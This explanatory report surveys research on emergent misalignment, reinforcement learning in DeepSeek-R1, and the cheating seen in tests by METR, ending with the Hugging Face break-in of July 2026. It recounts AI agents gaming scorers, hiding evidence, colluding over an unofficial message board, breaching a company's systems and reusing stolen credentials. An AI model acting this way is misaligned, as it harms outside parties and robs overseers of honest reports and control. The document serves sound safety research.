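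*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, first reported in February 2025. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. These were 6,000 requests for code, none of which mentioned security, and each answer was code with a security flaw and no comment. One answer copied a file as requested, but also gave everyone on the computer permission to change it.

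On new coding tasks, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. The researchers then asked it eight questions on other subjects. It suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband, and wrote that AIs should enslave humans when a user asked for three philosophical thoughts. The researchers used GPT-4o as a judge and excluded incoherent answers. The judge rated about 20% of the remaining answers as misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

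### What the controls rule out

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned other copies of the model on slightly different data. One copy was trained to imitate secure code written for the same requests and did not become hostile, so fine-tuning on code does not by itself make a model behave badly.

Another copy was trained to imitate the same insecure code, but in its examples the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. This model didn't become broadly misaligned either, so the flawed code can't be the whole cause. The researchers think the difference comes from the intention the answers imply. Someone who gives an unsuspecting user insecure code without warning is probably careless or malicious, but writing the same code for a teacher who asked for it is helpful.

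A third comparison used models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. They complied, but did not give harmful answers to innocent questions. The insecure-code model did give such answers, yet it usually still refused openly harmful requests, so it had not simply lost its training to refuse.

The effect also appeared in a model that had only been through pretraining, so it does not require the later safety training. This result is harder to interpret because the model answered every question with code, so the researchers had to put their questions inside a programming task, where an answer could be both insecure code and a hostile message.

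### A character inside the network

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites GPT-4o's internal numbers as a combination of a few features from a very long list. Each feature corresponds to a direction, which is a set of numbers. The researchers can add these numbers to GPT-4o's own to strengthen the feature, as in the Sokoban experiments, or subtract them to suppress it.

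Wang and colleagues picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million on the list, that had increased most when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice, then tested what each did. One had an especially strong effect. Adding it to the ordinary GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave much better. In ordinary text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, so the team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several other influential features related to sarcasm.

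Their explanation is that during pretraining, a network learns features for many kinds of character, including bad ones, because it has to predict text by many kinds of people. When developers later train it on bad answers, strengthening a feature for a bad character makes those answers more probable and so lowers the loss. The same feature also influences what the model writes about money, marriage and politics, so its answers on those subjects change too.

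Harmful behaviour can spread from one task to others because a network shares features across tasks, which is also what makes those features useful. Shared features are presumably also why instruction training in one language carries over to others. A network with separate features for every task would need far more examples to learn anything general, but a fault it learned in coding would probably affect only the code it writes.

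It is still necessary to explain why training does not settle on the narrow solution of writing insecure code and behaving normally otherwise. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, describe a theory of idealised learning in which the preferred solution is roughly the one with the lowest value of

n × loss + λ × log n

where n is the number of training examples and λ measures how complex the solution is. Suppose one solution's λ is lower by 10. With 6,000 examples, log n is about 8.7, so the simpler solution has an advantage of 87. It wins even if its average loss is higher by 0.014 per example.

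A malicious character and a normal assistant with one bad habit fit the insecure code equally well, so the choice between them would depend on λ. If the network already has a feature for malicious characters, strengthening it may be simpler than learning an exception that applies only to code. Gradient descent does not follow this theory exactly, and nobody has measured λ for these two solutions. But Anna Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that broad misalignment is easier to induce than the narrow kind.

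Several other findings suggest that the feature exists before the harmful training. Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A single score per answer contains far less information than a written example, so the model probably didn't learn a new character from the scores. Some of these models also mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature in a normal model caused as many as 62% of its answers to be misaligned. The team also searched a million web pages for text related to these features and found stories about villains and domination.

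*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports extracting such a character from a model before any harmful fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used a model's internal numbers before fine-tuning to partly predict which questions it would later answer badly.

A model can even take on the character without any change to its weights. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), researchers put eight pieces of bad financial or sports advice in the prompt. When the prompt presented the advice as the model's own earlier answers, 32% to 34% of its scored answers to new questions were misaligned. The figure was about 1% when the same advice was presented as documents.

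### Doubts about the character explanation

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuned models gave less harmful answers to prompts that were less similar to the training examples. They measured this similarity for 822 test prompts using the original model's internal representations. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the correlation between a prompt's distance from the training examples and the harmfulness of the answers averaged −0.73. Models that were only told to act evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. If fine-tuning had given the models a new character, one might expect that character to appear across all the prompts.

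Li and colleagues found that rewriting the examples from advice to code, or from code to advice, without changing their content reduced the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%. They also doubt that there is a single direction for misalignment in general. A model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the direction associated with its own misalignment reduced this to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%.

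This is good evidence against a complete change of character. It is weaker evidence against Wang and colleagues' explanation, which requires only that training strengthens some character features, perhaps most on prompts that resemble the training examples. They had also found that training on insecure code strengthened a different mix of features than training on bad advice did. Models trained on the code more often expressed a desire for control, while those trained on the advice were more likely to give users harmful advice.

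### How easily the effect reverses

Wang and colleagues took the model they had fine-tuned on insecure code and then trained it on secure code. After only 35 steps of four examples each, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead left 0.5% misaligned, so good behaviour seems to spread through shared features just as bad behaviour does. Although the model trained on health advice gave few misaligned answers, it still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code.

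Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw an equally fast reversal when they trained a misaligned model on safe financial advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid reversal disappeared. They studied only one model, Qwen2.5-14B, but the same problem could have affected other tests of reversal. Jan Dubiński and colleagues also reported in 2026 that common remedies can hide the misalignment, so that a model passes the standard tests but misbehaves when something in the prompt triggers it.

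Prevention may be more reliable. In OpenAI's mixtures of good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was bad or 75% of the code was insecure. The toxic persona feature was already more active when 5% of the examples were bad, while the answers still looked normal. Developers could use such a feature as an early warning if they already know which one to watch.

### What kind of danger this is

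The 20% figure depends on the questions, the choice of judge and the threshold for a bad answer. Betley and colleagues selected questions that gave the model an opening to misbehave, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and it gave misaligned answers more often when they asked for answers in the form of code. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tried to measure the effect more carefully, with 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 sets of harmful examples. Copies trained on good answers to the same prompts showed almost no effect, so the harmful answers caused it. But two models with nearly the same overall rate of misaligned answers could misbehave in very different ways.

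In 2025, Edward Turner and colleagues produced models that gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of their answers were coherent, so incoherence does not explain the misalignment either.

A more important objection is that a model can say hostile things without pursuing a plan. The GPT-4o model gave acceptable answers four times in five, and when it expressed hostility, it did so openly to anyone who asked. A system planning to take power would have good reason to hide its hostility. Betley and colleagues themselves describe the behaviour as "non-goal-directed". They also found that the model was more willing to deceive and violated ethical norms more often in a test based on social decisions, but neither finding shows a lasting aim.

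Emergent misalignment weakens the idea that faults with no goal behind them are scattered and easy to repair, because one small set of examples pushed many behaviours in a harmful direction at once. Villains in stories often have plans, so if developers gave such a model access to a computer and a long task, it might imitate a villain's pursuit of a goal as well as a villain's speech. The goal would come from human writing, without anyone having rewarded the model for pursuing it. This is speculative, but it means that avoiding rewards for outcomes does not guarantee a system without goals.

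### When cheating spreads

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study in which training did reward an outcome. Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce it at the UK AI Security Institute, and they describe its method and their attempt in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). Anthropic gave a language model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, either in the prompt or by training it on made-up documents. It then trained the model by reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, which is called reward hacking, and afterwards it also misbehaved in tests unrelated to coding.

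Golechha and colleagues tested four open models from the Olmo and GPT-OSS families. All four learned to cheat when the prompt described the cheats, even though it also told them not to cheat. Only the two Olmo models learned to cheat when they had the documents alone. The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent, as these results for the Olmo models trained on documents show.

| Model and run | Average over six tests | Questions from Betley and colleagues | Framing a colleague |
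|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 2.5% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 3.5% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 2.1% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 2.7% | 15% |

Most of the increase came from one test, and part of the smaller model's score may be unrelated to cheating, because a version trained without the chance to cheat also got slightly worse. In two of the four models, training on the documents alone increased misbehaviour before reinforcement learning began, an effect Anthropic had not found. Some of the harm in those models therefore came from imitating text. Wang and colleagues got an intermediate result when they trained a model to cheat on real coding problems. The model became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but it scored 0% on their main test of misalignment.

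In Anthropic's study, optimisation seems to have led the model to cheat, and the network seems to have let the cheating affect its other behaviour. Rewarding test results had also led to cheating in GenProg, a program that evolved code to pass tests, when it produced a sorting program that only returned an empty list. A language model has features for character that cheating can strengthen and other behaviour that it can affect, while the sorting program had neither.

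If this is right, developers should be able to stop cheating from leading to broad misalignment without stopping the cheating itself. Anthropic reported doing this by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but it no longer became broadly misaligned, much like the GPT-4o model that wrote insecure code for a teacher. This remedy changes the effect of the shared features but leaves the faulty reward in place, so developers would still have a model that cheats.

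## DeepSeek-R1: reinforcement learning added to a language model

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the language model R1 in January 2025. It also published R1-Zero, an experimental version that shows more clearly what reinforcement learning adds to a pretrained network. R1-Zero started as DeepSeek-V3 Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion weights. DeepSeek trained it only by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and gave it no worked solutions to imitate. The network kept the same design and size, so its improvement came from optimising for correct answers.

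### How R1-Zero learned

The model wrote out its reasoning and a final answer 16 times for each question, as Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. A program compared each final answer with the known one, or ran the model's code against a set of tests. It rewarded the model for correct answers and for marking which part was reasoning and which was the answer. The reward did not depend on whether the reasoning was sound.

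The training then compared each answer with the other 15:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards in the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and, leaving aside the reward for layout, each of those earns 1 point. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. Training makes the text of the right answers more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable, with limits on how much the model can change at once. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from the question. DeepSeek ran 10,400 training steps with 32 questions in each, or about 5.3 million answers in total.

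DeepSeek measured R1-Zero's progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult contest for school students. Its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking the most common answer from several attempts raised the score to 86.7%. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports the single-attempt score as 71.0%, the figure in the first version of DeepSeek's preprint, but the revised preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and the later article in *Nature* both give 77.9%.

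The model's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. It began to check its work and try other approaches, and at one point in training it suddenly wrote "wait" much more often. DeepSeek had not rewarded longer answers, but R1-Zero came to use extra time because this helped it earn its reward, like the Sokoban agent that walked in circles before touching a box. Its accuracy jumped after DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length late in training, so some of the improvement came from more computation per answer.

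DeepSeek did not use neural networks to grade answers to the reasoning problems, because it had found that models learn to exploit such graders during long training, much as the attacks on KataGo exploited its neural network. It did use them to train the finished R1 to be helpful and harmless, which no simple program can check, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because more steps might have led to reward hacking.

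R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which made it hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered the model's performance. Optimising only for correct answers therefore does nothing to keep a model's reasoning readable, although people who want to supervise the model may depend on reading that reasoning.

### Whether training created the ability

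R1-Zero might have learned new ways of reasoning, or it might have learned to use more reliably what pretraining had already given it. Researchers try to tell these apart with a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that is right 1% of the time has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶) of being right at least once in 256 attempts.

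A model can therefore become more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but less likely to solve it in many. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 60% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on one attempt rises from 1% to 30%, but its average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts falls from 92% to 50%.

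Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The tests covered mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. The trained versions solved more problems when allowed a few attempts at each, but the base models overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, reinforcement learning raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts.

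Lucky guesses could explain some of this. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right answer about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on AIME problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. For five of the six problems they could judge clearly, at least one attempt had reached the answer by correct reasoning. The pattern was the same in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

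They also measured how much probability the base model assigned to the trained model's answers, and found that it already tended to give such answers, though they checked only two problems this way. By contrast, a small model trained to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning solved more problems than the original small model at every number of attempts. DeepSeek had likewise found that small models gained more from imitating R1 than from the same reinforcement learning. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning draws on abilities a model already has, because a small model has fewer of them.

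In 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia found that longer training can teach a model to solve some kinds of problem on which it had previously failed in every attempt. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The model improved most where it had been weakest, but on some mathematics tests they saw the same narrowing as Yue and colleagues. One of the coding models that Yue and colleagues tested had trained for only 832 steps, and they left open whether more training would change their result.

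Xumeng Wen and colleagues questioned the measure in 2025. They used another model to check the reasoning and counted an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. On AIME problems, the base model no longer caught up with the trained model. This suggests that more of the base model's correct answers were guesses than the small sample read by Yue and colleagues had indicated, although the checking model can also make mistakes.

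The dispute continued in 2026, when *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* claimed that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model if it trains on a curriculum, meaning problems in a planned order of difficulty. There is good reason to expect a curriculum to help, because a model that is right 1% of the time and gives 16 answers per question has only a 15% chance of producing even one correct answer to learn from. If it is right 0.01% of the time, the chance is about 0.2%. Training on easier problems could raise its success rate on harder ones until some of the 16 answers are right.

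Guo and colleagues conclude that pretrained models have "substantial potential" for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computation bring it out. This probably explains most of R1-Zero's results. Its starting model already solved 15.6% of the AIME problems on one attempt, after pretraining on much more text than any person could read. Reinforcement learning on a randomly initialised network of the same size would almost never have produced a right answer to reward.

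But pass@k can understate what reinforcement learning contributes. A base model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts is useful only to someone who can recognise the right attempt. Reliability matters even more when a task has many steps. On a task with 100 steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time finishes 90% of the time. An agent acting in the world often can't retry, so a more reliable model can complete tasks that the base model could not complete in practice, even if the base model could sometimes do each step.

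### Cheating on tests

The evaluation group METR found a less welcome effect in o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had also trained with reinforcement learning. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its code searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer, returned that answer, and disabled part of the timing so that the code appeared to run almost instantly.

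METR caught o3 cheating in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large set of tasks. The rate was much higher on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems.

| RE-Bench task | Runs with cheating | All runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up a program for a graphics processor | 6 | 24 | 25.0% |
| Build a system for solving programming contests | 12 | 28 | 42.9% |
| Speed up a script for training language models | 21 | 21 | 100% |
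| All RE-Bench tasks | 39 | 128 | 30.4% |

These counts appear in *Recent frontier models are reward hacking*, another copy of METR's post. METR suspects the rate was higher on RE-Bench because the model could read the whole scoring program there, which made the program easier to exploit and may have prompted the model to try. The tasks were also harder.

Ignorance of the rules does not explain o3's behaviour. METR showed o3 one of its own plans to cheat and asked ten times whether it followed the user's intention, and o3 answered no every time. Telling it not to cheat made almost no difference when the task was to speed up the training script. o3 cheated in 14 of 20 attempts even when the prompt said the work would help scientists and have real consequences. METR knew of only one comparable case among the people who had done its tasks, although they earned more for higher scores. However,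 people had other ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

A small replication, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, found that the model cheated in all 10 runs of one task. Clearer instructions didn't help, but telling the model more about the situation reduced the cheating to 3 runs out of 10. The model had also shown signs of recognising that it was in a test, so it may have been treating the task as a kind of game.

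Unlike the sorting program that GenProg evolved, o3 could work out how to defeat its tests and explain why its developers would object. Optimisation led both systems to cheat, but o3's neural network gave it far more ways to do so.

METR points out that o3 received no reward for its score in these tests. The most likely explanation is that similar cheating had earned rewards during training, and the tendency carried over to tests that resembled the training tasks. The CoinRun agent similarly kept running to the right after the coin had been moved. It is hard to tell whether o3 had acquired a general aim of scoring well or many tricks for defeating scoring programs, and METR's counts don't show which.

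METR considered the cheating fairly harmless, because the resulting programs usually failed in obvious ways and o3 openly described what it was doing. It was more worried that if developers punish every case of cheating they detect, training may favour cheating they can't detect, as happened with Ofria's digital organisms. It suggested fixing the faulty scoring program instead of punishing the model.

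The problem persisted a year later. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In some tasks, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

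METR nevertheless found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported this behaviour, since more serious misalignment would then probably come to light too. It said it might worry more if future models appeared to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. According to METR, telling hidden misbehaviour apart from a real improvement requires deep access to the company's internal systems. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

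METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a wider study of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The study concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing. The agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test at the time.

### How long a task models can finish

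Cheating has made it harder to measure what models can do. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. It measures length by how long a skilled person needs. To find the horizon, METR fits a curve of roughly this form to the model's results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

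METR's estimate for Sol depended almost entirely on how it counted the runs with cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that METR used over 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day. A horizon of 270 hours therefore requires extending the curve far beyond the longest task, and small differences in performance on the longest tasks can change it greatly. If b is 0.6, for example, horizons of 11.3 and 270 hours correspond to success rates of 45% and 84% on a 16-hour task. METR considers none of the three estimates a robust measurement, and thinks Sol was not far beyond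 other leading models.

The usual method is still the fairest way to measure how much honest work a model can do. It may underestimate the model's ability, because a run that ended in cheating might have ended in a real solution if the loophole had been closed. Someone worried about a model breaking into computers would have another reason to look at the runs METR counted as failures, since finding hidden source code also takes skill.

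Even so, the trend is clearly upward. METR estimated a horizon of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023. In late 2025, using an earlier version of its tasks, it estimated 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, and in May 2026 it estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR calculated in January 2026 that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic were closer to four months.

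METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its present tasks, so this measure can no longer show how quickly the best models are improving. It also covers mostly software tasks with clear success criteria. Reinforcement learning works best on these tasks because a program can check the result, and models may be further behind on work that is harder to grade.

### The software around the model

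A language model only produces text. To act as an agent, it needs a harness, which is software that shows the model what has happened, carries out its commands and controls how much of its earlier work it can see. ARC-AGI-3, a test published in March 2026, provides a rare measurement of how much the harness can contribute. Its small interactive puzzles come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the aim. People can solve all of them, but the best AI system scored about 0.5% when the test was released.

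ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reported two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness (the software around the model) that ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The model was the same in both cases, so the 37-point difference came from the harness.

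This result doesn't clearly support any side of the dispute over whether networks are powerful because of learned features, scale or optimisation. The harness managed the network's memory, but it did not change what the network had learned or search for the best move as AlphaZero does. Presumably Astra could already solve nearly all the puzzles but lost track of useful information under the standard arrangement. A weaker model might gain little from the same software. The 62.7% figure is better for comparing models, while 99.9% better reflects what Astra can do when its developer runs it.

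A safety test of a model in one harness may therefore underestimate what the same model can do in another. The harness may also affect how a model behaves, since METR believes that the prompts in its testing software influence how often models cheat.

### The "hot mess" study

A model that exploits scoring programs is at least consistent in what it does. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether the mistakes of reasoning models are usually like this or are more like accidents. They ran each model at least 30 times on the same question and split its errors into a consistent part, called bias, and a random part, called variance:

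error = bias² + variance

Suppose a model writes a program that should pass a test, and the program fails in one run out of five. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average squared distance from a perfect score is 0.2. The average score is 0.8, which is 0.2 short of perfect, so the squared bias is 0.04. The remaining 0.16 is variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", and here it is 80%. If the model failed every time, the share would be zero.

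The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that was random. Harder questions need longer reasoning, but difficulty did not fully explain the result. When the researchers compared attempts at the same question, the longer ones had more random errors even though their accuracy was similar.

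The effect of size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and on easy questions their remaining errors were more consistent. On the hardest questions, their errors were more random, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. As these transformers grew, their consistent error shrank faster than their random error. The researchers interpret this to mean that a network learns the right objective sooner than it learns to pursue it reliably over many steps.

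If the same holds for more capable systems, Hägele and colleagues expect those systems' failures to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is evidence for Conjecture's view that the danger lies in unreliable networks. They also found that averaging several attempts reduces random errors, but an agent whose actions are irreversible can seldom make several attempts.

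Critics objected mostly to the study's conclusions. RobertM (2026) argued in the LessWrong post *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* that the study defines "incoherence" technically but draws conclusions as if the word had its ordinary meaning. He thought no result from the study could have supported claims about future systems. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the results also fit an explanation unrelated to the models being tested. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main finding but argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

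The arithmetic supports part of this criticism. On a single pass-or-fail test, the random share of a model's error equals its pass rate, so a model that fails once in a hundred runs scores 99% for incoherence, even though nobody would ordinarily call it incoherent. This can't explain the finding about longer attempts, because they were about as accurate as shorter ones, but it makes comparisons between stronger and weaker models harder to interpret.

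One of the study's authors agreed in the discussion that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. He described the measure as the consistency of errors across separate attempts. The study did not examine whether errors within a single attempt fit together.

That gap matters for judging danger because an agent might choose a different harmful aim in every run and still pursue it competently throughout that run. The measure would count most of this as random error. Likewise, the fine-tuned GPT-4o that gave misaligned answers 20% of the time would score highly for incoherence, but an agent that made a harmful plan one time in five and could carry it out would be alarming.

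Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, defended the results. He agreed that better models will act more like optimisers for the outcomes they were trained to achieve, but said the study was about what happens when they fall short. In his view, a model whose errors are mostly random is safer because its copies will not share one wrong goal. He also expected measured trends to predict the behaviour of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. His measure would count a system's scheming to gain power as consistent error, which made up a shrinking share of the total error in the study.

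But he made an exception for models whose training rewards the wrong thing, and so does the paper. Its tasks had clear right answers, and the researchers believed that the models' training had rewarded roughly those answers. They worry that if the reward is faulty, consistent error would come to dominate as models improve, because more capable models are better at earning the reward they are given. METR's tests of o3 suggest that this is already a practical problem. When asked to speed up a training script, o3 cheated in all 21 runs, so its cheating on that task was not random.

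## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were language models trained with reinforcement learning, and nobody had told them to break in. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can attack software through a known weakness. METR had seen the same kind of cheating in o3, but this time it extended beyond the test to a real company's systems.

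ExploitGym has 898 tasks. In each one, the agent must use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a flag, a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It then ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel, each supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a closed environment without internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% are impossible to solve with the specified weakness.

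Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the incident for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents improvised a shared message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents ran their own code on 41 parts of the system that serves Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

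### What the agents were after

Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted these flags. But the agents had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a second check would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness. OpenAI had not included that check, but the agents spent days trying to get around it. They attacked Hugging Face partly because they hoped to find records of earlier test runs there that would reveal how the scoring worked.

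Wijk and colleagues looked for motives in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have more than one motive.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
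| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60 of them, and finding solutions or records for about 30. OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions. The two motives overlap, since a record of someone else's attempt might reveal both a solution and how the scorer works. But knowing how to fool the scorer would help with every task, not just the one a stolen answer solves. Either way, the agents were trying to get a passing score without doing the task as set.

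These findings have serious limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them about 1,300 transcripts but could remove non-public information from what they published. They could not run the main model themselves. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so copies of GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading and produced the figures in the table. The investigators had no time to check those figures carefully. Sol had taken part in the attack, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. The investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

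The evidence that the agents were breaking the rules is much stronger than the evidence about exactly why. Their instructions allowed them to exploit only the specified weakness, and they discussed this restriction at length. Many also acknowledged that Hugging Face was outside the task. One gave this reason for continuing: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A few agents held back. One refused to join because it judged the activity malicious. Another asked the other agents for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. It dropped the idea when one of them objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system). The agent that objected had found the first working Hugging Face login details and posted them for the others to use. Between three and six agents considered alerting a person to what was going on, but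 none did.

### What training had rewarded

OpenAI reviewed the reasoning its models had written during training and found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and earned a reward, so training made that behaviour more likely.

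Another agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent gave itself full control of the computer and changed the time directly, which also earned a reward. In one of the training runs behind the main model, this kind of probing of the surrounding systems became more common as training went on.

Agents had also begun to leave each other notes during training. On 12 May, an agent that could not find a file it needed wrote "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" OpenAI trains its models to divide up work through an official collaboration tool, and believes they generalised from this to other channels. In the run OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

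This is unusually direct evidence that reinforcement learning contributed, because it comes from the training itself. But it is not a controlled experiment, and a model that becomes better at using computers will find more ways to misuse them, so some increase might have occurred even if training had never rewarded the behaviour.

The impossible tasks also mattered. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part. An agent can earn its score honestly on a solvable task, but on an impossible one it can only give up or cheat, and OpenAI had trained its main model not to give up.

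### Bengio's explanation

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, blames the way developers train these systems in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published on 11 September 2026. He argues that reinforcement learning makes a system goal-seeking. Rewards adjust the network only during training, but afterwards the system behaves as if it were still receiving them. It searches approximately for the actions most likely to achieve its goals, and a larger model trained for longer searches better. Pretraining also gives the model goals, because it learns to imitate text written by people who had goals. He says that words like "seek" and "try" are shorthand for this mechanism, not claims about consciousness.

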